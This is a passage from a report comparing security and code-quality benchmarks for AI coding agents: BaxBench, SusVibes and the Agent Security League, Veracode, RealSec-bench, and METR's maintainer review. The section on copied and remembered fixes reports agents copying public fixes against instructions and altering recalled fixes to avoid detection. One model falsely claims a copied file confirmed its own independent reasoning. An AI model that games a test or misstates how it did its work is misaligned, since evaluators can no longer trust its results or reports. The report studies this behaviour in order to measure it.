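However, o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced working but exploitable backends on almost the same share of all tasks, 31% and 30%. Claude Opus 4.5 produced many more secure backends and fewer broken ones, but about as many that pass functional tests and can still be exploited. Two models from different companies don't establish a trend, and the benchmark may have changed slightly between the two tests. The comparison does show that the secure pass rate can rise a lot without reducing the number of dangerous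 releases.

### Telling the model to be careful

The easiest remedy is to ask for secure code. BaxBench has one version of each task with a generic reminder to follow security best practices, and another that lists the specific weaknesses the exploits will test. Vero and colleagues call the second reminder unrealistic, since a developer would have to foresee every vulnerability in an application that has not been written yet. They included it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

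Patir and colleagues ran OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on all 392 tasks, once in each of four set-ups: the plain task, a security prompt, a round of self-critique in which the model reviews and rewrites its own code, and the Codex agent. The table shows their results beside the leaderboard scores that Farinha quotes.

| Model and set-up | Correct | Correct and secure | Exploitable share of correct programs |
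|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, generic reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, list of tested weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, no reminder | 52.6% | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, security prompt | 53.8% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, self-critique | 38.5% | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, Codex agent | 58.2% | 41.8% | 28.1% |

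A generic security reminder is worth including because it raised Claude Opus 4.5's secure pass rate by 10 points and barely reduced the number of working programs. Listing the tested weaknesses added only another 2.5 points, partly because fewer programs then worked. Even with the list, about one in seven of the model's working programs was exploitable, so the lack of a reminder explains only part of the problem.

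Self-critique made the programs that still worked safer, but it broke so many others that the secure pass rate fell. Patir and colleagues found the same pattern on CWEval, a benchmark of short functions, where they could trace the causes. In one task, the model replaced the requested encryption method with a more modern one, which is sensible in general, but the task's own decryption code could no longer decrypt the result.

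Missing knowledge probably does not explain most of these failures. Patir and colleagues also gave four AI systems 6,382 questions about secure coding rules, such as why a program should check the input it receives. Average scores on the three rule catalogues ranged from about 86% to 97%, yet the same systems often failed to apply such rules at the right place in a program. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports consistent results. It introduces BRACE, a method that identifies the likely risks of a particular task and adds them to the prompt. On a separate set of C++ tasks, a small model wrote safe code 94.4% of the time with these hints and 14.1% of the time with randomly chosen ones. The hints therefore need to match the task's risks, which a person or a tool must first identify.

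### Supplying the security requirements

Farinha argues that benchmarks such as BaxBench are slightly unfair. A well-run company decides which security requirements an application must meet before anyone writes it, but BaxBench penalises models for failing to meet requirements it never gave them. A low score can therefore mean that the model cannot write the protection, or that it left the protection out because the prompt did not ask for it.

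To separate the two, Farinha reran BaxBench in October 2026 and supplied requirements from his own security manual. A program searched the manual using only the task text. In the main run, an agent selected the relevant requirements and added them to the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote one FastAPI application for each of the 28 scenarios.

| Prompt | Working programs | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
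|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 26 of 28 | 17 | 65% |
| Requirements supplied | 21 of 28 | 18 | 86% |
| List of tested weaknesses | 27 of 28 | 23 | 85% |

The requirements raised the secure share to the level reached with the "unrealistic" reminder, without drawing on any knowledge of the tests. That is promising for unsupervised production, because a company could write such requirements once and have software attach them to every task. But the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18. With the requirements supplied, the model failed functional tests in six scenarios that it had passed without them.

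In four of those six cases, the code was stricter than the tests allowed. One program would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark provides. Another required a password of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register with "pass1". A third rejected a request with an extra field that the specification does not mention. Most security reviewers would welcome at least the first two of these restrictions. The remaining two of the six failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a validator that rejected every valid expression.

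Farinha also tried the requirements with Claude Opus 4.7 running as an agent in Claude Code, in FastAPI and in Flask, another Python framework. With the requirements, the number of programs that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 16 to 15 in FastAPI and from 18 to 16 in Flask. He then replaced the weak passwords, short keys and invalid card numbers in the tests with values that follow published standards. After this change, the count in FastAPI was 20 with the requirements and 17 without them, and in Flask it was 19 in both cases.

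The evidence is thin because Farinha evaluated his own manual and chose the new test values after seeing the results. With 28 tasks, the main run also had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one that listing the tested weaknesses produces on the leaderboard. When requirements were supplied, the security tests could not finish on 10 of the 28 programs, compared with 5 without them, because the stricter programs rejected inputs that the exploits needed. Some of those rejections are real protection, but others only stop the test from logging in and would not stop an attacker who registers with a longer password. The results make it likely that stated requirements improve security, but they do not yet show that more of the resulting programs are fit for release.

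BaxBench's functional tests can fail a working program because of its security precautions, so the benchmark may understate the performance of models that add the most precautions. SWE-bench Verified produces similar false failures when its tests require names and details that the task description doesn't give.

### Exploits against static analysis

Many security benchmarks use a static analyser, a program that reads code without running it and looks for known patterns of weakness. This takes much less work than writing exploits, because the same patterns work for any number of tasks. But analysers raise false alarms and miss real weaknesses, and their quality varies between languages and frameworks. For example, an analyser that flags every use of eval would also flag a calculator that first checks that the text contains only digits and operators. If it has the pattern only for Python, it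 would miss unsafe uses of eval in Ruby.

An exploit tests what the program does, so if it retrieves a file that it should not be able to reach, the weakness exists, however the code looks. The same requests can test backends in all 14 frameworks. Patir and colleagues describe an exploit's result as a property of the code and a static label as a property of the checker. They add that a large share of the security results reported for AI-written code still comes from static checks of short functions.

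Another easy substitute for attacking code is to have a language model judge whether it is secure. Farinha also used DualGauge, a benchmark that works this way, and found clear errors in the judgments. In one task, a function had to calculate Fibonacci numbers and resist inputs that would keep it running forever. Given a huge input, the version written without requirements ran until the grading program stopped it after 60 seconds, but the judge passed it. In two other tasks, the judge marked every security test as passed even though the code had not run at all.

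Testing with exploits requires someone to write them for each application. An expert takes about three hours to construct a new BaxBench scenario by hand. Exploits also detect only the vulnerabilities their writer thought to test for.

### Why the scores are an upper bound

A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands one may still be vulnerable to other attacks. If no exploit flags a secure program by mistake, the measured share of secure programs is therefore an upper limit, and the true share is probably lower. BaxBench runs between one and four security tests on each scenario. In Farinha's main run, none of the 28 programs written without a reminder limited how fast a client could send requests. No test checks for such a limit, and 17 of the 28 programs counted as correct and secure.

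The size of this gap was unknown until researchers attacked the same programs with other exploits. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2026) describes a system in which language models write whole BaxBench-style tasks, including the exploits. Four models first write sample backends for a scenario. GPT-5 looks for weaknesses in them and writes an exploit for each one. Without looking at the exploit's code, it then makes a matching version of a sample backend, repairing the weakness if the original had it and introducing it if not. The system accepts the exploit only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one.

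On BaxBench's own 28 scenarios, the generated exploits marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the experts' exploits did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's secure pass rate was 60% with the experts' exploits and 44% with the generated ones, while the share of correct programs stayed at 81%. Testing with more attacks therefore raised the share of its working programs found to be exploitable from about a quarter to nearly half.

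Von Arx and colleagues inspected all 71 generated exploits by hand and found one unsound, so the lower score mostly reflects real weaknesses in the applications. In 11 scenarios, the generated exploits tested the same weakness as the experts' exploits but more thoroughly, for instance with more variants of an attack. In 6, they covered additional weaknesses. For example, in a scenario that searches files, the experts had tested whether an attacker could read files outside the permitted folder, and the generated exploits also tested whether an attacker could run commands.

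Even the generated exploits are incomplete. Among 2,227 programs that passed both sets of functional tests, the generated exploits missed 164 that the experts' exploits caught, mostly because they did not check for passwords stored as plain text. When von Arx and colleagues asked people to judge whether the exploits for a scenario were thorough enough, the judges often disagreed. There is no agreement on when a program has survived enough attacks to count as secure.

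Some faults in BaxBench lower the score, so Vero and colleagues' upper bound does not always hold. Exploits meant to exhaust a server's memory or processor often penalize a program for handling large requests in a way the specification didn't rule out. Von Arx and colleagues considered so many of these penalties spurious that they left the whole category out of their main results, which include the 60% and 44% above. They also found incorrect functional tests in two scenarios, which account for 28 of the 392 tasks, or about 7%. One of these scenarios asks for an animation with a given frame duration, and its test treated milliseconds as seconds, so it failed nearly every correct program.

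With the resource-exhaustion tests excluded, the share of working programs that withstand the attacks is a reasonable upper bound on the share that are secure. The overall secure pass rate is less safe to treat as an upper bound, because faulty functional tests can lower it while missing exploits raise it.

### New and larger applications

Von Arx and colleagues also used their system to create AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new scenarios. Each scenario cost less than $4 in model fees and took about two hours to generate, plus 15 minutes for a person to check. The easy scenarios have one endpoint, the medium ones three on average and the hard ones five, compared with an average of 1.9 in BaxBench.

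Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the models tested. It wrote correct backends on 81% of the easy tasks, 84% of the medium ones and 83% of the hard ones, so its functional scores did not fall as the applications got larger. Its secure pass rates were 36%, 40% and 25%, respectively. On the hard tasks, about 70% of its working backends were exploitable. Every additional endpoint gives an attacker another way in, which functional tests do not measure.

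The new scenarios also help check for contamination, because no model could have seen them in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40% on the medium set, close to its 44% on BaxBench with generated exploits. If memory of BaxBench had inflated its score much, the difference should be larger. A benchmark written by a language model could favour that model, so von Arx and colleagues built another 40 scenarios with different models. The models ranked in almost the same order, and none did noticeably better on the tasks it had helped to create.

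The types of weakness are changing too. On the BaxBench calculator task, about 97% of 222 working programs resisted attempts to run commands, so the textbook mistake with eval has become rare. Attacks on databases through malicious text also fail against most programs. Models do much worse with cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a page and it runs in other visitors' browsers. Only 56% of working forums and 38% of working recipe sites passed that test. Users may trust a model's code too much because it avoids the best-known mistakes.

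### Whether the models were "not yet ready"

Vero and colleagues concluded that the models of 2025 were "not yet ready" to write such software on their own. They regard success on BaxBench as necessary for readiness but not sufficient. For the models they tested, the evidence supports this conclusion well. The best model failed 63% of the tasks, and faults in the tests could explain only a small part of those failures. About half of the working backends from the tested models had a known vulnerability.

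The conclusion applies to programs that strangers can reach. A script that tidies up files on one person's computer faces almost none of these attacks, and BaxBench results provide little evidence about whether someone needs to review its code. No benchmark of this kind measures how often attackers would find and exploit a particular vulnerability.

The tested applications are small, while real backends have dozens of endpoints. Larger size alone seems to make security worse, as the hard AutoBaxBench tasks show, although a company's existing code may already handle logins and permissions, which removes some chances to make mistakes. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) also found problems in a fuller application. In 12 sessions, they had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build a web application with accounts, file uploads, search and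 administrator controls. The instructions described the features and left the security decisions to the agents.

Amplifying, which published the study, reports that applications built with Claude Code passed 84.7% of the main security tests and those built with Codex passed 83.3%. Each application faced 25 of these tests, so the average one failed about four. The framework mattered far more than the agent. Applications in FastAPI passed 92% to 96% of the tests, while those in Next.js, a JavaScript framework, passed 73% to 75%. A company could reduce its risk by choosing the framework for its agents. Twelve sessions on one application are too few to show how general these results are, but they make it hard to argue that the problem is limited to toy programs.

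The single attempt per task matches how people use such tools. More attempts would not help much, because functional tests cannot show which programs are secure, and a company that commissions a new application has no expert-written exploits to test it with.

The missing review step is a better objection, since an agent can test its own work before handing it over. Von Arx and colleagues told agents to write tests for both the function and the security of their backends, then compared the results with single answers from the same models given a generic security reminder. On the original BaxBench tests, using Codex raised GPT-5's share of correct and secure programs from 52% to 59%. The gain came from writing more working programs (74% against 57%), and the exploitable share of those programs rose from 9% to 20%. With Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct and secure programs fell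 from 70% to 54%. The agents' instructions did not include the generic reminder, which may explain part of the difference. Still, agents that tested their own security did not produce safer programs than models that had only been reminded about it. Patir and colleagues similarly found that Codex helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini mainly to finish working applications. They gave their agents no exploit results and suggest that such feedback would help more.

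The hardest objection to answer is that the tested models are old. Claude Opus 4.7 is the newest model for which Farinha reports BaxBench results. In his 56 agent runs without supplied requirements, it wrote 47 working backends, and exploits broke 13 of them (28%). Those runs used two popular Python frameworks, where models tend to do well. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger at most coding tasks, so these older scores cannot establish that they are unready. General progress in coding is not enough to establish readiness either, because on the hard AutoBaxBench tasks a model could write working code 83% of the time and leave most of it open to attack. Some newer models have security results from a different kind of test, such as security company Endor Labs' Agent Security League, in which agents change existing projects.

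## Security when agents change existing projects

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. An agent that adds a feature to a large project has to work out how the project handles logins, permissions and untrusted input, and write code that doesn't let anyone bypass those protections. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of this kind of work built from security mistakes that programmers had made and later fixed in real projects. "Vibe coding" means asking an agent for software while hardly looking at the code it writes.

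### How an old mistake becomes a task

Zhao and colleagues began with more than 20,000 changes that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They kept the changes that were made to Python projects and also updated the project's tests, since those tests may detect the vulnerability. They then made each task in four steps.

1. They went back to the version of the project just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable.
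2. One AI agent deleted the feature's code, and another wrote a request to build the feature. The request describes what the feature should do and does not mention security.
3. A third agent compared the request with the repaired code, line by line. If the repaired code did something that the request did not call for, the process started again with a larger deletion.
4. The researchers ran the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both the functional and the security tests. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

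The current set has 186 tasks and covers 79 types of weakness. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution changes 175 lines. The agent can run the project's functional tests while it works, but it never sees the security tests.

In one task, the agent has to rebuild the function that the web framework Django uses to check passwords. Some accounts have no usable password, so the result for them is always "no". The secure version still runs a slow dummy calculation before it returns that result. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned it immediately. The result was correct, so the functional tests passed, but an attacker who times the replies can find out which usernames exist.

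Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the research harness SWE-agent, produced working solutions for 57.0% of the tasks, the most of any combination in the paper. Its secure pass rate was 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions contained the old flaw. None of the 12 combinations had a secure pass rate above 12.9%.

All of these agents had been given a general security reminder. Zhao and colleagues also tried telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, which raised the secure pass rate from 11.8% to 15.1% (about six more tasks) and slightly lowered the functional score. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, the secure pass rate was 14.5%, but the functional score fell to 50.0%. The lack of a security requirement in the request therefore explains only a small part of the failures, at least for this model.

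### The Agent Security League

Endor Labs runs newer agents on the 200 tasks in the first version of SusVibes and publishes the scores. It first repeated four of the original experiments, and *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the secure pass rates were within 3 points of the originals.

Endor Labs excludes 21 of the 200 tasks from the scores because passing their security tests depends on details that a solver could hardly guess. In a task from Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, the error message must contain "Spaces are not allowed". One agent blocked the attack and a wider range of bad input, but failed because it worded its message differently.

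The table shows selected results from March to November 2026 on the remaining 179 tasks. The first two rows come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the public leaderboard. Cursor is a code editor with its own agent.

| Agent and model | Functional | Secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
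| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

In April, Compagna wrote that agents were "not getting better at writing code that is secure". That is no longer true. The best secure pass rate was 17.3% at the time and had more than doubled by September, when Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reported 37.4%. (Two later Endor Labs posts give 36.9% for the same model, a difference of one task.)

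Functional scores also rose, however. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working but vulnerable solutions for about 45% of the SusVibes tasks in the original study, and Fable 5.1 did so for about 50% of the League's tasks. The two task sets differ slightly, but a company that released every change that passed the functional tests would have shipped about as many of these flaws with either model.

For such a company, the last column of the table is the most useful. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) reports that 67 of the 156 Fable 5.1 solutions that passed the functional tests were secure, or 43%. He gives an example from the compiler for Vyper, a language for blockchain programs. The repaired code copies a list's contents before storing its new length. If someone swaps those two steps, every functional test still passes, but a program can write outside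 the memory reserved for the list.

Haynes also estimates what it would cost to find the 67. He assumes half an hour per patch at $100 an hour, so reading all 156 would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for the agent's whole run. That difference might tempt a company to skip the reading.

Small differences between entries are not reliable evidence that one is better. When Endor Labs ran 20 of the tasks ten times, the secure pass rate had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and Compagna suggests allowing 2 to 3 points either way on the full set. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about that size. The harness can make a larger difference. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had a secure pass rate of 19.6% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor.

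### A task that only one agent solved

Home Assistant is open-source software for controlling lights, locks and other devices in a home. It keeps an error log, which can contain sensitive information. In 2018 the code published this log at a web address as a static file, which the web server sends without checking for a login, so anyone on the network could read it.

An agent that rebuilds this feature can easily make the same mistake, because serving the log as a static file takes one line of code and delivers it correctly. Fable 5.1 first read the existing tests and the code that checks logins and serves static files. It noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check" and instead wrote a small handler that goes through the login check. It then ran the tests and reviewed its changes. The task took 3.3 minutes and cost $1.66.

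No other combination on the leaderboard had solved this task securely. Like Fable 5.1's code, the official fix uses a handler behind the login check, but the two differ in several details. Compagna found no sign in the log that the agent had looked up the official fix. The decisive information was in a project file that the request gave no particular reason to open.

### Copied and remembered fixes

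The fixes for all these flaws are public, so an agent can pass the security tests without working out a fix itself. In early League runs, agents could still access the project's version history, and SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 copied from it in 163 of 200 tasks. Its secure pass rate was 64.0% with those solutions and 1.5% without them.

Endor Labs then hid the history, told the agents in the prompt not to copy, and searched their logs for copying. Some agents downloaded the repaired file from GitHub instead. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of Mako, a text-template library, among the packages installed for testing. It reproduced the code character for character and wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently", though its log contains no earlier draft.

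A model that remembers the fix from its training data does not need to look anything up, which makes recall harder to detect. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, describes the evidence that Endor Labs uses:

- long comments that match the official fix word for word, sometimes including its typing errors
- exact names of settings that appear in the fix but not in the task
- the catalogue number of the vulnerability, which nobody had given the agent
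- a pass on one of the 21 unscored tasks, where the tests demand wording that an honest solver would be very unlikely to choose.

Software flags suspicious solutions, and a language model then reads the agent's log and both patches to decide whether the agent cheated. In the June audit, 137 of the 182 confirmed cases of cheating involved a model reproducing a fix it remembered. Endor Labs has since started checking the order of an agent's edits too, because a model may write the remembered fix and then alter it. Fable 5.1 did this in 12 of its 17 confirmed cases.

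Removing these solutions put Fable 5.1 ahead of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's secure pass rate fell from 46.4% to 32.4%, and Fable 5.1's fell from 41.3% to 37.4%. The percentages imply that Opus 5 lost 33 working solutions, 25 of them secure. Only 58 of the remaining 132 were secure, so recall helped more with security than with function. Recall varies greatly between models. Endor Labs confirmed no cases for GPT-6 Astra (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*) and two for Claude Sonnet 5 (*Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code*).

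Whether recall should count as cheating is debatable. Compagna accepts that human programmers also use what they have seen before. If an agent remembers the safe way to write part of Django, a company that works on Django benefits. But recall doesn't help with private code, so a score that excludes it is more informative for most companies.

That score may be too low because it counts every recalled solution as a failure, and the model might have solved some of those tasks without its memory. Excluding the 33 tasks raises Opus 5's secure pass rate from 32.4% to about 40%.

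The most recent entry, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, from November, describes the new model as "not more secure" than Fable 5.1. Endor Labs had removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions for recall. At least 42 of those were on scored tasks, since only 21 tasks are unscored. Leaving out the recalled tasks gives Fable 5.2 a secure pass rate between 48% and 57%, and Fable 5.1 about 40%. This comparison assumes that the recalled tasks were about as hard as the rest, which nobody has checked. Still, the equal published scores are weak evidence that security did not improve, and the low functional score probably reflects the removals more than any loss of skill.

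Detection can also miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a fix and writes it in its own words, so some recall probably remains in the scores. One possible remedy Compagna mentions is to disguise the projects, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did with SWE-bench Verified.

### Who runs the tests

Endor Labs sells security products for AI-written code, including one that its leaderboard page advertises as "the security harness your coding agent is missing", so the company benefits when agents score badly. There is still reason to trust the general result, because university researchers wrote the benchmark and found the same gap first, and Endor Labs has reported large improvements when they occurred. The decisions about recall deserve more caution, because they can move a score by 14 points and depend on the company's own judging system.

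A second study that uses SusVibes also has vendor backing. The security company Checkmarx funded it and says it did not influence the design or conclusions. In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) reports that the study's researcher, Ilya Kabanov, tested four models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short pieces of code. The models produced working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the solutions were both working and secure.

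Kabanov also tested remedies. A reminder to follow good practice added 1 to 8 points on the tasks in real projects. When the models first had to write a threat model (a list of likely attacks and defences), 43% to 49% of solutions worked and were secure. A separate security review afterwards raised this to 47–56%, at four to five times the computing cost. These gains are much larger than those Zhao and colleagues got from naming the weakness, perhaps because newer models make better use of such guidance. However, some models named the right defence in their plan but left it out of the code.

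### Why the percentages differ between benchmarks

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security score of about 56% for 11 models in summer 2026, almost unchanged from 55% in the company's first report. Veracode, which also sells security tools, uses 80 short tasks in four programming languages. Each task is one function with a gap and a comment describing the missing code. The model fills the gap without tools or access to a surrounding project, and Veracode's static analyser checks the result for one of four weaknesses. Veracode does not test whether the code works, but it checked a small sample by hand and found extremely few cases where code was secure only because it did not do the task.

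The average depends heavily on which weaknesses a benchmark tests. Across all models Veracode has tested, 87% of solutions avoid outdated encryption and 83% avoid database injection. Only 15% prevent cross-site scripting, and 12% prevent log injection, in which an attacker slips false entries into a program's records. A benchmark that tested only the first two weaknesses would average about 85%, compared with about 14% for one that tested only the last two.

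Veracode attributes the difference to the context available to the model. The safe way to write a database query is the same everywhere, but to protect a log, a programmer has to know which values come from users, and often can't tell from a single function. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation of the models, but it is at least partly a limitation of the test, because an agent in a real project can look up where a value comes from.

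*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 105 tasks from 30 real Java projects. No model got more than 6% of them both right and secure in one attempt. This is far below Veracode's 56%, but the two results are hard to compare because log injection accounts for 56% of the RealSec-bench tasks, and Java is the language with the lowest scores in Veracode's tests. The models were also older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had to write each function without an agent's tools. The best of them produced working code for only 16% of the tasks, so most attempts failed because the code did not work.

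RealSec-bench also shows how much the checking method matters. Its first check is the static analyser CodeQL. When experts examined 89 of CodeQL's alarms, only 45% were real. After a panel of language models filtered out likely false alarms, 82% of the remaining alarms were real.

| Benchmark | Task | Security check | Must the code also work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | New server program | Exploits | Yes | 56% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
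| Agent Security League | Feature in a Python project | Hidden tests from the original fix | Yes | 37% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Veracode | Gap in one function | Static analyser | No | 56% (average of 11 models) |
| RealSec-bench | Function in a Java project | Static analyser and model judges | Yes | Under 6% (all five models) |

The two 56% figures in the table measure different things. Progress is best tracked within a single benchmark, although the models tested change from one edition to the next. Veracode's summer figure, for example, predates GPT-6. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported at the end of October that Claude and GPT-6 models were now ahead and that progress was slow.

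### Tasks that people once got wrong

Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human programmer once built insecurely. Fable 5.1's score of 37.4% therefore doesn't mean that most of its everyday changes are insecure. Many changes, such as a new column in an internal report, offer few chances to make a dangerous mistake.

To estimate the risk in ordinary work, a company would need to know how often its changes contain a trap of this kind, which none of these studies measures. If one change in 50 did, and the agent left the flaw in 57% of those, as Fable 5.1 did in its working solutions, 1,000 changes would introduce about 11 vulnerabilities. The true figure for a given company could be much lower or higher.

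The choice of tasks also distorts any comparison with people. A task enters the benchmark only if the original programmers' version of the feature fails the security tests, so those programmers would score 0%. The results therefore do not show that Fable 5.1 writes safer code than human programmers. Other programmers given the same requests would surely get some of them right. Measuring how many would require giving the tasks to programmers who do not know the fixes, with the same instructions and tools. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Endor Labs reports such an experiment.

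The results have no human baseline, so they can't show whether agents are more or less careful than the people they might replace. They do show that functional tests are not enough to approve changes that affect logins, permissions or untrusted input, whoever writes the code. The original flaws got past those same tests and whatever review the projects had at the time. Nobody has published how many of Fable 5.1's 89 working but vulnerable solutions a competent reviewer would have stopped, which would be the most useful number for a decision about unsupervised production.

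The hidden tests also cover little of a solution's security. A SusVibes task has on average 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests, all aimed at the flaw that someone had already found and fixed. The true share of secure solutions is probably lower than the measured share, as on BaxBench, where a second set of exploits exposed many more vulnerable programs.

Until June 2026, the League's scoring program compared the number of failed tests with an allowed number without checking which tests had failed. In a task from the image library Pillow, it marked a solution secure because only two tests had failed and three failures were allowed, but one of the two was the task's only security test. In other tasks, it rejected solutions that had passed every security test. Endor Labs rescored most of the leaderboard after finding the fault, and GPT-5.4's secure pass rate in Codex rose from 17.3%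 to 21.8%.

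## Whether maintainers would accept code that passes the tests

Maintainers of an open-source project review proposed changes and decide which to merge (add to the shared code). They are responsible for a change after merging it, so they look at much more than whether the tests pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested how often patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would also pass this kind of review.

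### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, in private copies of the old projects, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. To see how consistent such decisions are, METR also had them review 47 reference patches that the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

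METR treats 68% as the baseline for human work under these conditions and divides every acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

On average, the normalised acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of the agents' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23% (33% after normalisation). The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human patches. METR says "roughly half" of the passing patches would not be merged, even after adjusting for noise. With normalisation, these averages put that share at about 42%.

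METR reports that the difference appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It also remained under a looser standard that counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the gap, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human-written reference patches. With only 47 of those patches, the true rate could be about 13 points higher or lower, which would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR also concedes that maintainers may have recognised some of the reference patches. If they did, the 68% is too high, which makes the agents' normalised scores too low.

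METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which disadvantages the agents. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found valid work on only one task. But it did not choose those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found many tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. On the other hand, METR helped the agents by removing their leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

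### The weaker finding on progress

Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR calls this difference only suggestive. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score.

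A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same data, that models had not improved at programming for more than a year. Its evidence was that a flat line predicted each model's acceptance rate from the other models' rates with a smaller squared error than a rising line did (0.0100 against 0.0129). Five points are too few to support that conclusion, because a sloping line fitted to four noisy points often predicts the fifth badly even when there is a real trend. Commenters also pointed out that some of the five models were not their companies' best, and that the series stops just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a clear improvement.

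METR does not claim that the gap reflects a lasting limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. The maintainers reviewed the code without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, co-author Joel Becker says that even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly if capabilities double every three to six months.

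The lack of human feedback in the study is less of a weakness when judging readiness for unsupervised production, where nobody would comment on the agent's work anyway. The lack of continuous integration matters more, because a company that releases unread code would still have these automated checks, and an agent could use them to correct its formatting and some of its mistakes.

### Why the maintainers said no

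The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main categories: core functionality failures, where the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs; breakage of other code; and poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards.

The reasons attempts failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without doing the job. With Claude Opus 4, a substantial number of attempts moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on code quality.

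The rejections for core functionality are further evidence that faulty patches can pass the tests. Yu and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. If the same share of METR's passing patches were wrong, faulty behaviour would explain between a quarter and a third of the rejections. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different agents, and a maintainer who only reads the code can miss a fault that a test would catch.

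METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller and earlier study, also suggests that much of the problem lies outside the core function. Staff reviewed 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large projects with high standards, and judged none of them ready to merge. Four had passed the project developers' tests. One of these still had a fault in its core function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had formatting problems. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable.

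### How FrontierCode grades a patch

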